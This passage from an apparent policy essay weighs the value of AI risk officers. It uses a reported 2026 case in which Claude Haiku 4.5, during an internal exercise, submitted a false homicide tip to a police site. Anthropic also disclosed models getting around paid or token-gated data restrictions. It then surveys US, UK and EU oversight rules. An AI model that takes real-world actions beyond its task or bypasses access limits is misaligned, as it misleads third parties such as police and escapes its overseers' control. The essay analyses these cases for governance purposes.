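A small incident on 18 July 2026 shows which of a risk officer's powers might matter in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing an internal exercise in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

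Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the tip form and described seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reported that the delay angered the department. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

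Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and others, including models that got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

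The table lists what an officer with particular powers could have changed in a single case. The entries are hypothetical reasoning, not evidence that an officer would have used those powers well.

| Step | Power that could have changed it | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff let a model carry out tasks on live websites | Authority to suspend the exercise or set conditions | The officer had to foresee that the model might send real forms |
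| Claude sent the tip | None in time; only an automatic block on sending forms | A block would also stop harmless tasks, such as searching a library catalogue |
| The tip went unnoticed in the records | Access to logs, with a regular search for submitted forms | A search finds only what someone tells it to look for |
| The police heard 81 days later | A reporting deadline | A deadline may start only when the company notices the incident |

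Only one of the officer's three powers, the authority to suspend, could have prevented the tip, and only if the officer had used it before 18 July. The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July were an obvious reason to restrict live web access in other tests. An officer who did so that day would have acted about ten weeks before Anthropic announced its own restriction, but 12 days too late to prevent the Philadelphia tip. The restriction would also have had a real drawback, because developers need to test how models behave on the web before customers use them there.

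If the tip went unnoticed for most of the 81 days, access to logs would have done the most to shorten the delay. A deadline would have helped more if staff noticed the tip early but were slow to tell anyone. For example, if they noticed it on day 60, a 72-hour deadline like the GDPR's for data breaches would have required the company to tell the police by day 63, saving 18 days. If they noticed it on day 78, the deadline would have saved no time. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware also gives it a slight reason not to look, so the law would need to add a duty to search.

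Such a deadline would also have to cover minor incidents. A false tip that landed in a spam folder injured nobody and would probably not count as critical under a law aimed at catastrophes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also focuses mainly on catastrophic risks. But the harm was limited partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control, and the same weakness could have sent a false report to someone who acted on it. Shipping's safety code encourages crews to report small mishaps for this reason, and an AI risk officer could collect such reports in the same way.

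## Would a named AI officer change firms and agencies that deploy AI?

Far more organisations use AI than build it, so a mandate on deployers would create many more officers than a mandate on AI labs. The US government already has such a mandate for its own agencies, which have had to name a chief AI officer since 2024. The agencies have become much better at publishing plans, but their record on applying safeguards is patchy, and nobody has measured what the officers contributed.

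### Chief AI officers in the US government

The requirement began with a March 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave agencies 60 days to name an officer. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept the post but put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly.

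Under the current memorandum, the officer promotes AI across the agency, advises its head, maintains an inventory of its AI uses and oversees compliance with the rules on risk. The same person therefore encourages the agency to use AI and checks whether it does so safely, two jobs that banks keep separate.

The strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train the staff who operate it and offer appeals where appropriate. The agency must stop using any such system that does not meet the requirements.

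The officer has considerable power over which systems these rules cover. The officer can classify a system as high-impact, which can force the agency to add safeguards or shut it down. But the officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and can exempt small pilot projects. An officer under pressure to expand the use of AI could use these powers mainly to loosen the rules.

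The memorandum lets the officer hold another post, and most do. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched for the officers of 266 agencies in October 2024 and found 80 whom agencies had publicly named. Of these, 71 (89%) held another post, most often chief information officer. A 2025 count of 17 officers by the news site FedScoop found that 13 also ran their agency's information systems, data or technology.

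Some officers told Wang and colleagues that a small agency might not have enough work for a full-time AI officer. Officers at larger agencies saw the benefits of a full-time post, partly because answering Congress and the press takes so much time. Money was also short. About 65% of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The agencies that did, excluding the Department of Defense, requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work.

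Many officers have not stayed long. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, covers 25 agencies. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered agencies to use instead of "AI" that September.) It lists the officer as unknown at six agencies, including the departments of Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, and as acting at seven others. The journalists relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, so some of the six may have an unannounced officer.

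### Better plans, incomplete inventories

By October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a statement that they did not use AI, according to Wang and colleagues. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order required. The officers may have contributed to this improvement, but the White House also followed up more closely and gave agencies a template.

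Inventories have been harder to get right. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published before the mandate, found that only 5 of 20 agencies had given complete information about their AI uses. GAO made 35 recommendations, many of them about inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July 2025, more than a year after the deadline for naming an officer.

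The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. The agency had adopted a machine learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but did not report it. In 2024 it compiled an internal list of 21 uses and said it would publish an inventory, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left. Naming a person was therefore not enough here. GAO recommended written procedures and clearly defined roles.

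The number of uses in an inventory is a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began counting research projects. This is similar to the detection effect, because better reporting and greater use both raise the count. The FBI's public inventory, by contrast, may undercount its uses. In August 2026 its top AI official said it had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in the inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*. The FBI may have approved some of them after compiling the inventory.

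### Which systems count as high-impact

An agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In the 2025 inventories, agencies classed about 12% of uses as high-impact. They listed another 110 uses that officials had decided were not high-impact, although the rules presume they are.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its uses that way. One HHS system that lost its stricter label extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department said the system only pulls data from notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. Even if so, a mistake could delay finding a child's parents. An independent officer could make the most difference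 in these classifications, because the chief AI officer can overrule them. The inventories do not show how often officers have done so.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
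|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for another |
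| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Justice, Transportation, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Published no update |

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. But it had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed. It had also relabelled a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 as a pilot, a status that can exempt a system from the rules. A long partial shutdown of the department may explain some of the delay but not the deletions.

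The department also retired a tool it had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. If it retired the tool because the tool could not meet the requirements, that would be a real change in conduct. But the department gave no public reason, and it may have retired the tool because it was useless.

Homeland Security missed the deadline even though it had a chief AI officer at the time, who was also its chief information officer. There is little other evidence in the federal record of the officers' effect, because every agency had to name one at about the same time and the same memorandum imposed new duties on safeguards. A comparison with earlier years would not be between having an officer and having none, because a 2020 order had already directed agencies to name an official responsible for AI. Neither GAO nor Wang and colleagues estimated the officers' effect.

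Most of this evidence also concerns paperwork, and an agency can complete an impact assessment and still wrongly refuse someone benefits. Researchers could use the high turnover to learn more, by checking whether appeals overturn more decisions at agencies that have lost their officer than at agencies that have kept theirs. The officer's effect would still be hard to isolate, because officers often leave when an administration changes, as do many other people who affect how well an agency runs.

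### British managers who answer for AI

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives at financial firms answerable for their own areas, including the use of AI there. Regulators have not asked firms to name an AI officer. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the executive in charge of lending must take reasonable steps to prevent the AI from treating customers unfairly. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that this arrangement works without a new senior manager role, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

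Making the executive who benefits from an AI system responsible for it leaves less room for the licensing problem suspected at banks than appointing a separate AI officer would. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable steps when the executive doesn't understand how the system works and may have bought it from a supplier.

That lack of understanding is common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Most split accountability among three or more people or bodies. That could let executives blame collective decisions again.

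The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, criticised the regulators for being too passive. The committee wanted them to move away from a "wait and see" approach and run AI-specific stress tests (Reuters, 2026). Witnesses had complained of "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply (Mortgage Solutions, *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks*, 2026). The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI in their areas. It cannot force the regulators to act (*AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm HFW).

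With clearer guidance, a manager could show that they had, for example, checked the loan model's refusals for bias every three months, and a regulator could more easily penalise one who had not. Without it, cautious managers may avoid useful systems.

Neither regulator appears to have penalised a senior manager for an AI failure. They could probably do so under the existing rules, since the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer over a failed computer migration. But that fine came five years after the failure, so the lack of AI cases is weak evidence either that managers are controlling AI well or that the regime doesn't work.

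### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require deployers to appoint an AI officer either. It regulates how they use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
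- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that assess credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

The person who oversees a system has a narrower job than an AI risk officer but more direct power. A recruiter overseeing a tool that ranks applicants should be able to ignore its ranking or stop using it, while a DPO can only advise against using it. But the recruiter may know nothing about the company's other AI systems, and the Act gives them no special protection from dismissal and no reporting line to the board. It also doesn't ensure that they have enough time, and a recruiter with 300 applications to check by Friday may accept nearly every recommendation.

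These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of whether assigning oversight to particular people reduces harm, but researchers have time to collect data on deployers before the duties begin.

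### Giving the job to the DPO

Many organisations will probably ask someone they already employ to oversee AI, and the privacy office is an obvious choice. In a 2024 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 69% of chief privacy officers said they had taken on responsibility for AI governance. Not all of them are DPOs in the legal sense, and the association's members may work at larger or more careful organisations than average.

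Giving the AI role to DPOs makes some sense, since high-risk systems often use personal data and DPOs already advise on impact assessments. But many DPOs are part-time and have no support staff, so AI work may take time away from data protection. They also may not be well placed to judge AI risks that have little to do with privacy, such as whether a hospital's system misses tumours.

The extra job can also create a conflict of interest like the one at issue in *X-FAB Dresden*. A DPO who advises on AI and monitors its use would probably not have a conflict, but one who chooses a recruitment tool, decides which applicant data it will use and approves its launch would be checking their own decisions. A company could avoid this by having the head of recruitment make those choices and the DPO review them.

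The American approach, in which a chief AI officer must promote AI as well as control it, would be difficult to copy in the EU. Such an officer would often help decide how the organisation uses personal data, so a company that gave this whole job to its DPO would risk breaking the GDPR.

### When an officer is worth the cost

A mandate could cost small firms a lot for little benefit. Consider a firm with 30 employees that uses AI to screen job applicants. If its officer is an employee who costs €60,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time overseeing the system, the firm pays €6,000 a year for that oversight. Suppose this reduces the chance of a serious incident from 10% a year to 7%. The officer is then worth the cost if the average incident does at least €200,000 of harm (€6,000 ÷ 0.03), including harm to applicants.

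If the firm uses AI only to draft letters, the risk might start at 1% and fall to 0.7%. An incident would then have to cause €2 million of harm to justify the same expense, and a badly written letter is unlikely to do that.

A large insurer, by contrast, could justify a full-time officer who costs €120,000 and achieves the same 3-point reduction if an incident would do €4 million of harm. An error that overcharged a million customers by €4 each would do that much. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much an officer reduces the risk.

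They do suggest that a law should depend on what an organisation uses AI for and how many people it affects, not only on its number of employees. A five-person firm that scores tenants for thousands of landlords can do more harm than a factory with 500 workers and a chatbot. Small firms could share an outside officer to save money, but that officer might be as distant as some of the outsourced compliance chiefs that SEC examiners criticised. Making an existing manager responsible, as Britain does, would cost less and might achieve as much.

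### How many firms a study would need

Researchers could find out whether an officer mandate works for deployers, because there are so many of them. Suppose 10% of firms have a serious AI incident each year without a mandate and 7% do with one. A study usually aims for 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. It also usually uses the 5% significance level, meaning that if there were no difference, it would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The standard values for these two choices are 0.84 and 1.96, so the calculation is:

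firms in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The study would therefore need about 2,700 firms in all. If a law required an officer at firms with 50 or more employees that use high-risk AI, researchers could use a regression discontinuity at that size. That design needs a larger sample than a simple comparison, often several times larger, because researchers must also separate the effect of the rule from the gradual effect of firm size. An EU-wide rule might cover enough firms.

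The study would also need a larger sample if many firms already had an officer. If the mandate led only 40% of firms to add one, and each new officer reduced the risk by 3 percentage points, the average rate would fall from 10% to 8.8%. Detecting that would take about 9,300 firms in each group, nearly seven times as many as if every firm added an officer.

Incident reports would be a poor outcome measure for such a study because of the detection effect. For recruitment tools, researchers could instead send pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnic background and compare the responses. For lending, they could ask independent reviewers to recheck a random sample of refusals. Both methods would detect harm that the firm had missed. Researchers would need to choose one kind of AI use and measure it the same way at every firm.

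The same study is impossible for frontier developers. If six of 12 labs had to appoint an officer and incident rates were the same as in the example, the six labs without an officer would have about 0.6 incidents a year between them, and the six with one would have about 0.4. The study would need 225 years to collect as many observations as the deployer study collects in one, and the labs, their models and the officers' jobs would have changed completely long before then.
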